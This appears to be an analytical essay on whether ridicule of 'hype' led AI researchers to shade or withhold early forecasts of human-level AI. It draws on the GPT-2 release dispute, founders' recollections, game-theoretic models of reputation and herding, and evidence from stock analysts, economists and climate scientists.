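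Not all of this was a penalty for optimism. Gardner complained about who got access. Sam Bowman of New York University, who would later criticise colleagues for making AI systems look less capable than they are, told Axios that the partial release would slow research without making anyone safer in the long run. Both could have made the same objections if OpenAI had been modest about its results. OpenAI also hadn't predicted when human-level AI would arrive. The critics who accused it of hype objected to its claim about what an existing model could do and how much harm it might cause.

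Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher, made the fullest case that OpenAI was hyping its work, in a blog post that Zeus News carries. He accepted that OpenAI's staff may have been sincerely worried. He had been aware of the risk since 2015, when he trained a network to write fake product reviews in the style of particular reviewers. But he thought OpenAI had a habit of using its blog to push immature work into the news, and he called the new results "interesting but not surprising". He expected any of dozens of equally strong laboratories to produce a similar advance within a month or two.

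Lipton was right that the method was familiar. Howard agreed, and guessed that another group could reproduce the model for about $100,000. But the improvement was unusually large. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* gives results from LAMBADA, a test in which a program has to predict a word that makes sense only in light of a long passage. The score, called perplexity, is roughly the number of equally likely words the program is choosing between, so lower is better. According to OpenAI, the previous best score was 99. GPT-2 scored 8.6, and people score between 1 and 2.

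In KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a former OpenAI intern compared GPT-2 with a model he had worked on in late 2016. He had searched the older model's replies for a single sentence that sounded plausible in context. GPT-2's story about English-speaking unicorns shocked him. He disclosed that he had friends at OpenAI, but Howard reported that every layperson he had spoken to was stunned as well. Specialists who knew that the method was ordinary seem to have given too little weight to its progress.

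Other people defended OpenAI. Kristian Hammond, a professor at Northwestern University, called the decision "amazingly responsible", and Howard told Axios that he thought OpenAI had done the right thing but explained it badly. Still, people who tried to bring worries about AI's risks into publishing met resistance from other researchers and from the field's institutions, according to *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Toby Shevlane's doctoral thesis on GPT-2 and later attempts to control how researchers share their work. Shevlane interviewed 42 members of the research community for the thesis between 2019 and 2021.

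OpenAI was ridiculed and lost some trust. Jack Clark, its policy director, spent days answering critics on Twitter. The digital-rights group EFF accused the company of listing general risks instead of providing a rigorous assessment, and warned against "existential fear-mongering about vague threats". But the ridicule evidently did not deter Microsoft. It invested $1 billion soon after OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in early 2019, according to the newsletter item *OpenAI Under Fire*.

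The argument over GPT-2 resumed in 2025, when OpenAI published a post on safety that treated its caution in 2019 as excessive and said staff had been cautious because they expected AGI to arrive in a sudden leap. Miles Brundage, who had taken part in the GPT-2 decision and later led policy research at OpenAI, replied that none of the caution depended on a sudden leap, and that many security experts had thanked the company for it (Nolan 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He thought the post set up a burden of proof under which people with concerns were "alarmist" unless they had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

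### What the founders remember

Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2010, has described the ridicule he faced from other researchers. In a 2020 MIT Technology Review article, part of which survives in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, he said that talking about AGI in the early 2000s "put you on the lunatic fringe". When DeepMind started, he and his colleagues still met "an astonishing amount of eye-rolling at conferences".

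Legg had made an unusually bold forecast in a 2011 interview, giving human-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. According to a profile in TIME, he had first arrived at 2028 about a decade earlier, as a software engineer, after reading a book by Kurzweil. He took the date seriously enough to go back to university and study AI. Kurzweil had therefore helped bring one of AI's most influential figures into the field, although in LeCun's view he had contributed nothing to the science.

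Legg told TIME that Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, had both thought he was "pretty crazy" to make that prediction. Their reaction shows how far his view was from the mainstream, but not that he was punished for it. If Hinton sincerely expected human-level AI to take much longer, he would have found Legg's date strange even if the field had never gone through an AI winter. And Bengio's doubts about the date didn't stop him from advising OpenAI.

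Some older evidence supports Legg's memory. In the 2011 interview he said that the main obstacle to work on AI's risks was cultural, and that the subject would "remain fringe" until people took the prospect of human-level AI in their lifetimes more seriously. He said this before Google bought DeepMind, when he had no famous success to make the story more flattering to him. And as late as 2020, Jerome Pesenti, then the head of AI at Facebook, could still say in print, in that year's article, that he disliked the term AGI and didn't know what it meant.

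Altman told Bloomberg that it was "impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014" and that people had been afraid to talk to him because he wanted to start an AGI project. Dyos (2025) reports in *Sam Altman says he 'stalked' his OpenAI cofounder* that he called the pursuit "cancelable". If that is accurate, the penalty was that people refused to collaborate, and it fell mainly on the researchers he approached, since Altman was an investor with no academic career in AI to ruin. But he doesn't name anyone who turned him down out of fear or say what they thought would happen to them, and Sutskever, whom he caught in a hallway at a conference, agreed to have dinner.

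In the same interview, Bloomberg's *Sam Altman on ChatGPT's First Two Years* (2025), Altman said the stigma helped with recruiting. The pitch was to come and build AGI, which he said was so "heretical" that it put off 99% of people and left the talented, original ones. Most founders would like to believe their first employees were talented and original. Altman also had a reason to stress how heretical the idea had been, because widespread scorn for it would make him seem more farsighted.

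Sam Altman also gave skeptics some reason to scoff. NDTV's *Be Wary Of Sam Altman's AI Doublespeak* (2025) reports that he admitted to Bloomberg he had once picked a "totally random" year, 2025, for OpenAI to build AGI. Anyone who dismissed that date in the 2010s would have been dismissing an unsupported claim, whether or not they knew about the AI winters.

The professional risk of a bold forecast also depended on where the forecaster worked. OpenAI's employees voted every year on when AGI would arrive, mostly for fun. Hao (2020), in *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World*, found that half of them bet on it happening within 15 years, while the wider field was still debating whether it was possible. Legg used to bring up AGI in job interviews at DeepMind, because many people found the subject "completely bonkers" and he wanted to see how applicants reacted. People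 who expected AGI soon could therefore find laboratories where nobody ridiculed the idea. University researchers, who had sceptical colleagues reviewing their grant applications, may have had to move to one of those laboratories to get the same freedom.

### Jobs, grants and papers

None of these accounts names a researcher who lost a job, a grant or a publication for predicting fast progress. Legg and Altman describe the stigma most vividly, and both did extremely well. Legg may have made his forecast public before he co-founded DeepMind. Frontier Voices' *Shane Legg* dates his forecast of even odds on AGI by 2028 to 2009, the year before. Either way, he held to it for years, and Google bought DeepMind, where he became chief AGI scientist.

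But these stories come from founders who succeeded. A student who gave up on AGI after a supervisor laughed, or who kept an early date out of a grant application, would have had no reason to appear in TIME or Bloomberg. Such a person might also have avoided any visible harm by backing down. The stories are therefore little evidence of how often bold forecasters suffered professionally, and they don't rule out that many held back.

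Scorn helped redirect LeCun's career, though it was aimed at a method rather than a forecast. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Oral History of AI* recounts his memory of a "black period" in which researchers ignored and mocked neural networks. He stopped working on them from 1996 to 2002 and spent part of that time on an image compression format. Mockery wasn't the only reason the field neglected neural networks, since they needed a lot of data and data was expensive. Still, if an established researcher could put his main idea aside for six years in that climate, a junior one could easily have decided to keep an early date for AGI to themselves.

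### The price of pessimism

Pessimists ran a smaller risk of looking foolish, partly because their forecasts took longer to test. LessWrong's *AGI skepticism* quotes Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote a famous book on minds and machines, doubting that human-like AI would arrive in "the next couple of centuries". If it arrives in 2150, his doubt will prove wrong, but nobody who heard him will be alive to criticize him for it. Musk, by contrast, promised a self-driving car for 2018 and had to answer for that promise the same year.

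Sceptics who belittled a system that already existed could be proved wrong much sooner, and some were criticised for it. Howard wrote that the academics who saw nothing in GPT-2 were missing the point entirely, but that is a milder rebuke than an accusation of staging a publicity stunt. The scientist who, in Altman's story, tried to talk reporters out of covering OpenAI suffered even less, because Altman didn't name him.

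Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of deep learning, has stated his doubts under his own name. When Legg wrote that AGI was not far off, Marcus replied in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent* that he seriously doubted it, and accused Legg of moving the goalposts. Nolan asked Marcus for comment for the 2025 article about Brundage, and Marcus called OpenAI's safety post "a way to hype AGI". His standing isn't a clean test, though, because the date he and Legg disagree about has not yet passed.

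TIME reports that in 2023 Hinton and Bengio both abruptly changed their minds and began to predict human-level AI within five to 20 years. The early end of that range matches Legg's date. They had won the Turing Award while they still thought his forecast was crazy, and their change of mind became important news because of who they were.

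## How does a penalty for boldness change what an honest expert says?

Even mild penalties such as jokes and eye-rolling can shift forecasts a lot, because someone who is very unsure of a date loses little accuracy by changing it.

### Uneven penalties and the date a forecaster names

Suppose a researcher has to forecast the date when AI will reach some capability. She loses *a* units of standing for each year her date is too early and *b* units for each year it is too late. She assigns a probability to each possible date according to what she really believes, then names the date that minimizes her expected loss.

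To find that date, imagine that she has one in mind and considers making it a year later. If the capability arrives after her date, the extra year saves her *a*. If it arrives before, the extra year costs her *b*. Write F for the probability she gives to arrival by the date she has in mind. On average the extra year saves her a(1 − F) and costs her bF, so she should keep choosing later dates until the two are equal:

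a(1 − F) = bF, which gives F = a/(a + b).

Statisticians call this date the a/(a + b) quantile of her belief. If the penalties are equal, the fraction is one half, and she names her median. If the penalty for being early is three times the penalty for being late, the fraction is three quarters, and she names a date that she thinks has a 75% chance of being too late.

How many years the penalty adds to her forecast depends on how unsure she is. Suppose her median is 20 years and her belief is lognormal, which means that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. If that curve's standard deviation (sigma) is 0.8, she gives a 50% chance to a wait of between 12 and 34 years, and a 10% chance to a wait of more than 56. That much doubt isn't unusual for a machine nobody has built. The wait she names is 20 × exp(0.8z) years, where z is the point on a standard bell curve that has the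 required fraction below it. For a 3 to 1 penalty, that fraction is 75%, z is 0.674, and she says about 34 years. For a 9 to 1 penalty, it is 90%, z is 1.282, and she says about 56.

Her private belief is the same in both cases. If she were more certain of it, with a sigma of 0.3, the same two penalties would lead her to say 24 and 29 years. So a penalty that hardly affects forecasts of next year's chips could add decades to forecasts of human-level AI.

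Ridicule may instead fall on any date that sounds wild, regardless of how accurate it proves. Suppose colleagues laugh at any forecast under 20 years but otherwise treat early and late errors alike. A researcher whose median is 15 years, again with a sigma of 0.8, expects to miss by 11.9 years on average if she says 15 and by 12.6 if she says 20. Saying 20 adds about nine months to her expected error, so a few jokes might be enough to change her answer. Under this kind of penalty, forecasts would bunch just outside the ridiculed range, and people who privately expect more than 20 years wouldn't change theirs.

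The same arithmetic shows roughly how much shading can explain. Researchers in the 2016 survey put AI's success at the Putnam competition 33.8 years away, and it took about nine and a half. If they had privately held the right median, with a sigma of 0.8, a penalty of about 17 to 1 would have been needed to make them say 33.8. Nobody has measured the real ratio, but 17 to 1 seems very high for a confidential questionnaire, so most of the researchers probably did expect a long wait.

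Readers can sometimes undo shading. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, point out that the error in an honest forecast can't be predicted from the forecast itself, but that it generally can be when the scoring is lopsided. A reader who knew the penalty and the forecaster's uncertainty could work back from 34 years to 20. People who read AI forecasts usually know neither, so they take the number at face value.

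### How silence makes "soon" sound worse

The quantile rule takes the penalty as given. One possible cause of the penalty is that it is hard to tell an expert who honestly expects an early date from someone who would give one regardless.

Suppose 100 people speak about AI in public. Twenty are hypers, who say "soon" whatever the evidence. The other 80 are honest experts, and at any given time 30% of them, or 24 people, have good grounds to say "soon". If the experts all say what they think, 44 people say "soon", and 20 of them are hypers. A listener who hears someone say "soon" should therefore raise their estimate of the chance that the speaker is a hyper from 20% to 20/44, or about 45%.

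The listener is being fair, since 45% is the correct figure. But an honest expert may not want people to think there is nearly an even chance that she's a fraud. If half of the 24 honest experts keep quiet, 20 of the 32 people still saying "soon" are hypers, and the chance rises to 63%. An expert who would accept 45% may find 63% too high and go quiet as well. If only one in ten of the 24 still spoke, the chance would reach 89%.

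Each expert who keeps quiet therefore makes it riskier for the rest to speak. None of them has changed her mind about AI or stated a false date, so this is selective silence, not shading. Conversely, if the 12 silent experts spoke again, the chance would fall back to 45%, and everyone who said "soon" would look more respectable.

In this example the hypers never adapt and the listener never finds out who was right. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) drops both assumptions. In its model, an advisor advises a decision maker on a question with two equally likely answers, 0 and 1. Her evidence is right more than half the time but not always. A good advisor wants what the decision maker wants, while a bad one always wants him to lean toward 1. He doesn't know which kind he has. After he acts, he sees the true answer, revises his opinion of the advisor, and consults her again on a new question.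 The good advisor cares about her reputation only because she wants him to believe her the second time.

Suppose a decision maker starts out 80% sure that his advisor is good, that her evidence is right 75% of the time, and that good advisors report their evidence truthfully while bad ones always say "soon". If she says "soon", his confidence that she is good drops to 67%. It then falls to 50% if the forecast fails. If the forecast comes true, it recovers only to 75%, still below the original 80%, because a bad advisor would also have said "soon". If she says "not soon", his confidence rises to 100%, even if she turns out to be wrong.

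Morris proves that whenever the advice carries any information, an advisor gains standing by saying 0 and loses it by saying 1, even if she knows for certain that 1 is true. As good advisors care more about their reputations, they say 0 more often, and anyone who still says 1 looks more suspicious. If the later question matters enough compared with the present one, the listener learns nothing from either answer to the present one.

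So the advisor withholds her evidence when she thinks being trusted later matters much more than the present decision. A researcher in 2012 was in a similar position if she thought no policy depended on when human-level AI would arrive, but wanted colleagues to believe her next paper.

Morris finds that reputational incentives can cause information to be lost but "cannot bias the decision", which counts against the simplest version of the fear-of-hype explanation. A listener who understands these incentives knows that "not soon" is the safe thing to say and gives it little weight, so on average the listener's beliefs come out neither too early nor too late. The forecasts mislead only readers who take them literally. People who tabulate dates from papers and interviews usually do take them literally, and they have no obvious alternative.

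The penalty also does some good. Some bad advisors say "soon" less often because they want to be believed later, and the decision maker learns something about whom to trust. Morris finds that these benefits may or may not outweigh the loss of honest advice. A norm against AI hype could therefore have silenced some experts who had good reasons for early dates and still left the public better informed overall.

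An expert who makes a bold claim may be suspected of incompetence rather than dishonesty. In an earlier working paper, Morris (1997) considered a competent scientist who sees something very surprising in her laboratory. Incompetent scientists report surprises more often because their evidence is noisier. If she publishes, people may take her later work less seriously, so she does better to build a record of conservative findings first. If the incompetent scientists are honest, she has this motive only when her finding is very surprising. A forecast of human-level AI within ten years would have been that surprising in 2010 but would hardly surprise anyone now.

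### The mechanic nobody hires

*Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) describes a case in which an expert's concern for her reputation destroys all the value of her service. The expert is a car mechanic, and *When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) sets out the details. Each car needs either a new engine or a tune-up, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. The motorist loses more from the wrong repair than he gains from the right one. An honest mechanic has the same interests as the motorist, but a bad mechanic always replaces the engine. Each motorist has one chance to hire the mechanic and can choose not to. He knows which repairs she has done before, but not whether the cars needed them.

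Suppose ten engine replacements in a row would convince everyone that a mechanic is bad, and an honest mechanic has already done nine. If the next car needs a new engine and he replaces it, he never works again. If he does a tune-up instead, he cheats this customer but proves that he's honest, since a bad mechanic never does tune-ups. If a right repair is worth 1 to him and a wrong one is worth -2, he gives up 3 today and can make it back by doing the right repair for three later customers.

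Motorists can foresee this. After nine replacements they expect a tune-up whatever the car needs, so they stay away. Nine replacements are therefore enough to ruin the mechanic, which gives him the same temptation after eight. The same argument then applies to every smaller number. If motorists had no suspicion at all, an honest mechanic could work honestly forever. But with any initial suspicion, however small, the most he can earn on average falls to zero as he becomes more patient (Wolitzky 2024, *Reputation in Markets*).

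In forecasting, saying "soon" is like recommending the new engine, and the reporters or officials who ask for a forecast are like the motorists. A researcher who has given several early dates has a reason to give one late date that she doesn't believe, to show that she isn't hyping AI. Listeners who suspect this have less reason to ask her. The parallel is loose, because few researchers give enough forecasts to build up a run of ten. But two of its assumptions fit quite well. Ely and colleagues find that the damage requires listeners who are free to walk away and who can mistake honest behaviour for the bad kind, and both are true of a reporter writing about AI. Even if motorists learn how the repairs turned out, that doesn't prevent the damage unless the information is perfectly accurate.

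Adding mechanics who are always honest on principle helps only if there are enough of them. Wolitzky explains that when both they and the bad mechanics are rare, the principled ones must far outnumber the bad ones.

Ely and Välimäki also show that the parties can avoid the loss if all of them have long-run objectives. That would make passing reporters a bigger problem than colleagues, who read each other's work for decades. But in a more recent extension, *Bad reputation due to incompetent expert* (2025), some recommenders lack expertise rather than honesty, and their career worries can shut down the whole market even if the customer is long-lived.

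### Staying close to the consensus

Experts may also stay close to the consensus simply because they want to look well informed, even if no listener would suspect a bold speaker of hype.

The standard starting point is *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990), which showed that managers may ignore what they privately know and copy other managers' investments. In their model, smart managers receive real evidence and dumb ones receive noise, and no manager knows which kind he is. Smart managers tend to see the same evidence, so two managers look smart when they agree. If an investment they both made fails, they can blame bad luck that fooled everyone. *Reputational Herding*, a set of lecture slides by Moreno de Barreda (2011), calls this sharing the blame.

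Scharfstein and Stein thought this overlap in the evidence was essential. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment with the same title, showed that it usually isn't. Suppose a field gives a 60% chance that some capability is far off, and each researcher's private evidence points the right way 65% of the time. The first researcher's evidence suggests "far off", and she says so. Everyone now puts the chance at 74%. The second researcher's evidence suggests "soon", which exactly cancels the first researcher's evidence and leaves him at 60% for "far off". To look like someone with good evidence, he should claim the evidence that is more likely to match the truth, so he says "far off" too.

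A third researcher learns nothing from the second, who would have said "far off" in any case, and faces the same choice. A hundred researchers could all give the same answer because of one person's evidence and a mild initial leaning. If the field had started at exactly 50%, the second researcher would have had no reason to prefer either answer. Scharfstein and Stein's argument for overlapping evidence depended on that special case.

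Ottaviani and Sørensen's 2006 model deals with numbers instead of yes-or-no answers. Suppose the consensus for some milestone is 50 years, a researcher's own evidence points to 10, and the two are equally reliable. Her honest estimate is 30, halfway between them. If she says 30, a trusting audience will work out that her evidence pointed to 10. But she thinks the truth is likely to be near 30, so evidence pointing to 10 will probably look inaccurate in the end. She therefore says 40, so that the audience will think her evidence pointed to 30.

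The expert moves her stated forecast toward the consensus even though her audience has nothing against early dates. If her evidence had pointed to 90 years, her honest estimate would have been 70 and she would have said 60. The model therefore predicts that forecasts will be too close to what people already believe, whether that is early or late. For AI, this makes forecasts too late only if the consensus was already too late, as it probably was after the winters. In 1960, the same motive could have pulled a doubter toward the optimism around him.

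If listeners expect experts to shade their forecasts, they correct for it, and experts can no longer convey a precise forecast. Experts instead give coarse answers, such as "early" or "late", that are right on average but leave out much of what they know. "Decades away" is an answer of this kind. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani tested a version of the theory in the laboratory in *Looking into Crystal Balls*. As the theory predicts, people reported more truthfully when the answer was more uncertain, but there were also two patterns in the results that the standard theory doesn't explain.

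### The smoke-filled room

These models all assume that experts calculate. In a 2017 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, argued that embarrassment could have a similar effect without calculation. Grace (2021), who led the 2016 survey of researchers, quotes the essay at length and disagrees with it.

Yudkowsky started from an experiment that the psychologists Darley and Latané published in 1968. They had students answer a questionnaire while the room gradually filled with smoke. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time. Of eight groups of three students, five neither reacted nor reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. A student sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10% of the time. In Yudkowsky's account, nobody wants to look panicky, so each person stays calm and glances at the others, who are staying calm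 for the same reason.

Yudkowsky thought a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, because few alarms mean a real fire. But an alarm creates common knowledge: everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody loses face by walking out. He thought people were waiting for a similar signal about AGI, some result after which they could worry openly. He expected no such signal before AGI itself, so he advised people to act on the evidence they already had.

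Grace tentatively accepts that fear of looking frightened makes people less cautious about danger, but she doubts that an alarm reliably frees them from embarrassment. In a filmed rerun of the experiment, a fire alarm rings too, and the people sitting with actors still stay in their seats. She also describes a 1979 department store fire that killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly been unwilling to leave before they paid or finished their meals. She isn't sure how good the evidence for that explanation is. A film and an anecdote don't prove much, but they support her doubt about alarms.

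If Yudkowsky is right, forecasters' opinions won't change until it's too late. Grace expects them to shift gradually as evidence builds up, discussion grows, and a few brave people speak early and accept the embarrassment, which makes it easier for the next person. This reverses the signalling example, because each new speaker lowers the suspicion that falls on the others. Hinton's and Bengio's change of mind in 2023 looks more like what Grace expects, since it happened in public and before anyone had built AGI.

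Darley and Latané leaned toward a different explanation, that people who see others relaxed often don't interpret the smoke as dangerous. Those who stayed in the room tended to say afterwards that they hadn't thought it was smoke. If so, their neighbours' calm had persuaded them, and they weren't hiding fear. Yudkowsky answers that people mistake the discomfort of standing out for real doubt. Either way, a researcher surrounded by sceptics could sincerely report a late date, and would report the same date on an anonymous form.

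The smoke-filled room experiment was also about reacting to danger, which is different from giving a date for AGI. A researcher could expect AGI within 15 years and see nothing to fear. The experiment explains the scorn for people who worried about AI better than it explains the dates in surveys.

### Ridicule now, results later

Audiences can react to a forecast the day they hear it, but they may have to wait decades to check it. Someone who says in 2015 that human-level AI will arrive by 2035 faces disapproval in 2015 and gets any credit in 2035. If she thinks she has an even chance of being right, and discounts future rewards by 5% a year, the credit has to be worth more than five times the disapproval to make up for it, even assuming people remember her forecast in 2035.

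In the example based on Morris's model, the listener's trust in the advisor fell from 80% to 67% as soon as she said "soon". It would later rise to 75% if she proved right or fall to 50% if she proved wrong. If the truth comes out only after she retires, trust stays at 67% for the rest of her career.

The delay also favors later forecasts when the audience penalizes equal errors equally. Suppose one forecaster says 10 years, another says 30, and the capability arrives in year 20. Both are off by 10 years, but the first is visibly wrong in year 10 and the second only in year 20. Discounted at the same 5% a year to the day of the forecasts, the first forecaster's penalty is 1.6 times the second's. By the quantile rule, that ratio would move a 20-year median with a sigma of 0.8 to about 25 years, a small shift that requires neither an AI winter nor hostility to bold claims.

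### When the penalty disappears or turns around

The simplest remedy is to judge forecasters by how far off they were and ignore how they sounded. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that if the audience commits in advance to such a rule, an expert does best by reporting her honest estimate. That commitment is hard to keep, because listeners who later know both the forecast and the outcome will want to use everything they know to judge the speaker. The rule is also practical only for questions that resolve soon, such as a tournament question about next year's benchmark results, because nobody can score a forecast for 2060 in time to affect the forecaster's career.

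Anonymity removes the penalty more directly, because listeners who can't connect "soon" to a name can't think less of anyone for saying it. It works less well if forecasters give the same number everywhere out of habit. Ottaviani and Sørensen also cite an analysis of one anonymous economic survey whose participants seemed to face much the same incentives as named forecasters.

Evidence that others can check also protects a bold speaker. Morris's result depends on "soft" information, such as an expert's feel for how a field is going. An advisor who could later prove what she had seen would have no reason to hide it. This may be why Moravec and Waltz based their rare dated forecasts on hardware trends, which any reader could look up, unlike a researcher's hunch.

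The effect also depends on which answers listeners suspect. Morris considers a case where some bad advisors always push for 1 and others always push for 0. If those are the only two possible answers, a good advisor can safely tell the truth, because neither answer marks her as bad. With a wider range of answers, advisors move toward the middle. For AI forecasts to fit this case, listeners would have to suspect people who say "never" as readily as people who say "soon". The reactions to GPT-2 suggest that in 2019 many researchers were much quicker to suspect people who said "soon".

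The incentive reverses when an audience rewards forecasters for standing out, as some do. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's contest model, many forecasters compete and the closest one wins the prize. A forecaster who is right about something everyone expected gains little, because many others share the prize. Forecasters therefore do better by moving away from the consensus, even if this makes their forecasts somewhat less accurate. The researcher whose honest estimate was 30 years, and who told a trusting audience 40, would say about 25 in such a contest.

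Experts who know they are unusually good have a similar motive. Well-informed people rely less on the consensus, so their forecasts vary more, and an expert can try to signal her talent by exaggerating her disagreement with it. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, combine reputation, contests and bias in one framework because real forecasters can face all three. An AI researcher whose honest estimate is 30 years could have good reason to say 40 to a grant committee and 25 to an investor choosing among a hundred start-ups.

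## Have such penalties distorted forecasts in other fields?

Stock analysts and economists forecast numbers that become public within months or a year, so researchers can compare the forecasts with the results, and sometimes with what happened to the forecasters' careers. Climate projections take longer to check, but climate scientists have faced accusations of alarmism similar to the accusations of hype in AI.

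### Stock analysts

Brokerage analysts predict companies' earnings, and the average of their predictions is called the consensus. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. Inexperienced analysts were also more likely to lose their jobs over forecasts far from the consensus, even at the same level of accuracy.

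The newcomers behaved as if they knew this. They stayed closer to the consensus than their seniors, revised their forecasts more often, and took longer to publish, which let them see other analysts' forecasts first. The accounts of AI in the 2010s describe ridicule but no lost jobs, so the analysts' careers are better evidence that boldness itself can damage a career.

Researchers have to infer the job losses, however. Marcelino's master's thesis, *How Does Past Forecast Behavior Affect Analysts' Employment Outcome?* (2015), repeated the test on American data from 1983 to 2013. She assumed that analysts had lost their jobs if their forecasts stopped appearing in the database, though some may have moved to a firm the database didn't cover. Bold analysts were again more likely to disappear from the database, but the effect was smaller than in the original study and weakened further after 2003,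 when new rules on conflicts of interest took effect on Wall Street.

Hong and colleagues measured a penalty for departing from the consensus in either direction, but the fear-of-hype explanation requires a penalty that falls mainly on one side. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, did find a one-sided incentive, but it favoured optimists. They followed about 12,000 analysts at 600 brokerage houses between 1983 and 2000 and recorded who moved up to a more prestigious firm or down to a less prestigious one. Extremely accurate analysts were about 52% more likely than others to move up. Among equally accurate analysts, those who often forecast above the consensus were 90% more likely to move up and 38% less likely to move down.

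Brokerages probably rewarded optimism because it helped them sell shares and win business from the companies their analysts covered. Hong and Kubik retell a story from the financial press about Merrill Lynch, whose technology analyst Jonathan Cohen relied on valuation models and couldn't accept company managers' figures. After he left, the firm hired Henry Blodget, a history major who willingly followed managers' projections. When the internet stocks Blodget had championed collapsed, Merrill Lynch gave him Microsoft to cover, an assignment many analysts wanted.

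Whether a penalty for boldness does any harm depends on who the bold forecasters are. Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, found that analysts with more experience, better records and larger employers were more likely to be bold. They also found that bold forecasts were more accurate than those that followed the herd, which suggests that the cautious analysts were leaving out things they knew. If AI were similar, the bold forecasts missing from the record would have been some of the best. Among economists, though, bold forecasts have tended to be worse.

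### Economists who want publicity

Lamont (2002), in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, found that economists' forecasts became more radical and less accurate as they grew older and more established. He used the forecasts of growth, unemployment and inflation that Business Week printed at the end of each year. According to The University of Chicago Magazine's *The Numbers Game* (1996), the forecasts covered 118 economists and 15 computer models from 1971 to 1992. For every ten years of extra experience, an economist's growth forecast was 0.22 percentage points further from the consensus, which is a lot for a number that is often only 2% or 3%.

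Economists who stayed with one employer changed little over their careers, while the 11 who founded firms named after themselves became much bolder, so age probably wasn't the cause. Lamont's explanation was that owners want publicity more than employees do, and that a bad forecast hurts a reputation less than a good one helps it.

Later tests support Lamont's result on owners better than the one on experience. *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, used a different survey and contradicted the result on experience. It suggested that a difference in method between the surveys might explain both findings. *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates* (Mitchell and Pearce, 2004) examined a panel of economists whose names and employers the Wall Street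 Journal prints beside their forecasts. After ten years on the panel, an economist's interest rate forecasts were about 0.04 percentage points closer to the average than a newcomer's. But economists at firms bearing their own names again made bolder forecasts, which were 0.13 to 0.22 points further from the average.

When Mitchell and Pearce allowed for fixed differences between individuals, the differences between industries were no longer statistically significant. Employers may therefore not be what makes forecasters bold, since people who like making bold forecasts may prefer some kinds of job.

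In *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999) offer an explanation based on who uses the forecasts. Regular users look at a forecaster's whole record, while occasional users are drawn to whoever did best last time. A firm that wants to attract occasional users therefore has the same reason as an entrant in a forecasting contest to depart from the consensus.

To test this, Laster and colleagues collected 1,197 forecasts of American economic growth that 129 firms had published in a newsletter between 1976 and 1995. Independent forecasters, who had the most to gain from publicity, differed from the consensus by an average of 0.82 percentage points. Industrial corporations, which used forecasts mainly for their own planning, differed by 0.37 points. Standing out didn't make the forecasts more accurate. Of 38 firms with long records, only one beat the consensus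 over the whole period.

The extreme forecasts fell on both sides of the consensus and largely cancelled out. In five of the six groups of employers, the average forecast was within a tenth of a point of the consensus. Forecasters seeking publicity in AI could likewise produce some very early dates and some very late ones without moving the median much.

These researchers couldn't observe what the forecasters privately believed, so they inferred the effect of incentives from differences between groups, such as owners and employees. A bias alone would have been weak evidence of that effect. *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, 2005) showed that standard tests can hardly distinguish an irrational forecaster from one who considers errors in one direction slightly worse.

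### Climate science and the fear of crying wolf

In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". They gathered earlier comparisons of actual outcomes with projections by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that periodically reviews climate research.

Their clearest case was sea level. The IPCC's 2001 report projected an average rise of less than 2 millimetres a year, but the sea rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Arctic summer ice also shrank faster than any model in the 2007 report had simulated. Temperature was much closer to the projections, rising by 0.33°C in the 16 years after 1990, which was in the upper part of the range given in 2001. The IPCC's first report had projected more warming and faster sea level rise than occurred.

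The projections tended to underestimate changes in ice and sea level, but not in everything. The comparisons covered short periods, and two of the main ones relied on much of the same data. Brysse and colleagues also accept that each error could have its own cause. For example, a climate that responds to warming in sudden jumps might keep changing faster than projected even if nobody feared looking alarmist.

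NASA was criticized in 1992 for warning of an Arctic ozone hole that didn't appear. That February, it said a large hole could open in the spring, because its aircraft had measured very high levels of an ozone-destroying chemical. The late winter was warmer than expected, the clouds on which the reactions take place didn't form, and there was no hole. The Washington Times accused the agency of crying wolf to serve an environmental agenda, and a scientist at another government agency implied that the work was "Chicken Little research". A NASA spokesman said there would be no further press release "until we have a complete story to tell". In 2011, after an unusually long cold spell, the Arctic did have an ozone hole comparable to some Antarctic ones.

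Brysse and colleagues also interviewed scientists between 2008 and 2011, and some described shading. Jonathan Shanklin, who had helped discover the Antarctic hole, said that scientists' best guesses for many of the IPCC's scenarios "were actually worse than those in the report". He thought assessments followed a "crying wolf principle", in which too many alarms destroy a scientist's credibility. Neil Harris, who had contributed to two IPCC reports, said that each had given too little emphasis to the more extreme possibilities. He thought this was partly because of what happened to Ben Santer, lead author of the chapter in the 1995 report that attributed global warming to human activity. Industry had "absolutely vilified" Santer, and Harris thought this made later authors more careful. Two interviews can't show how common this was, but both insiders described a gap between what scientists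 thought and what they published.

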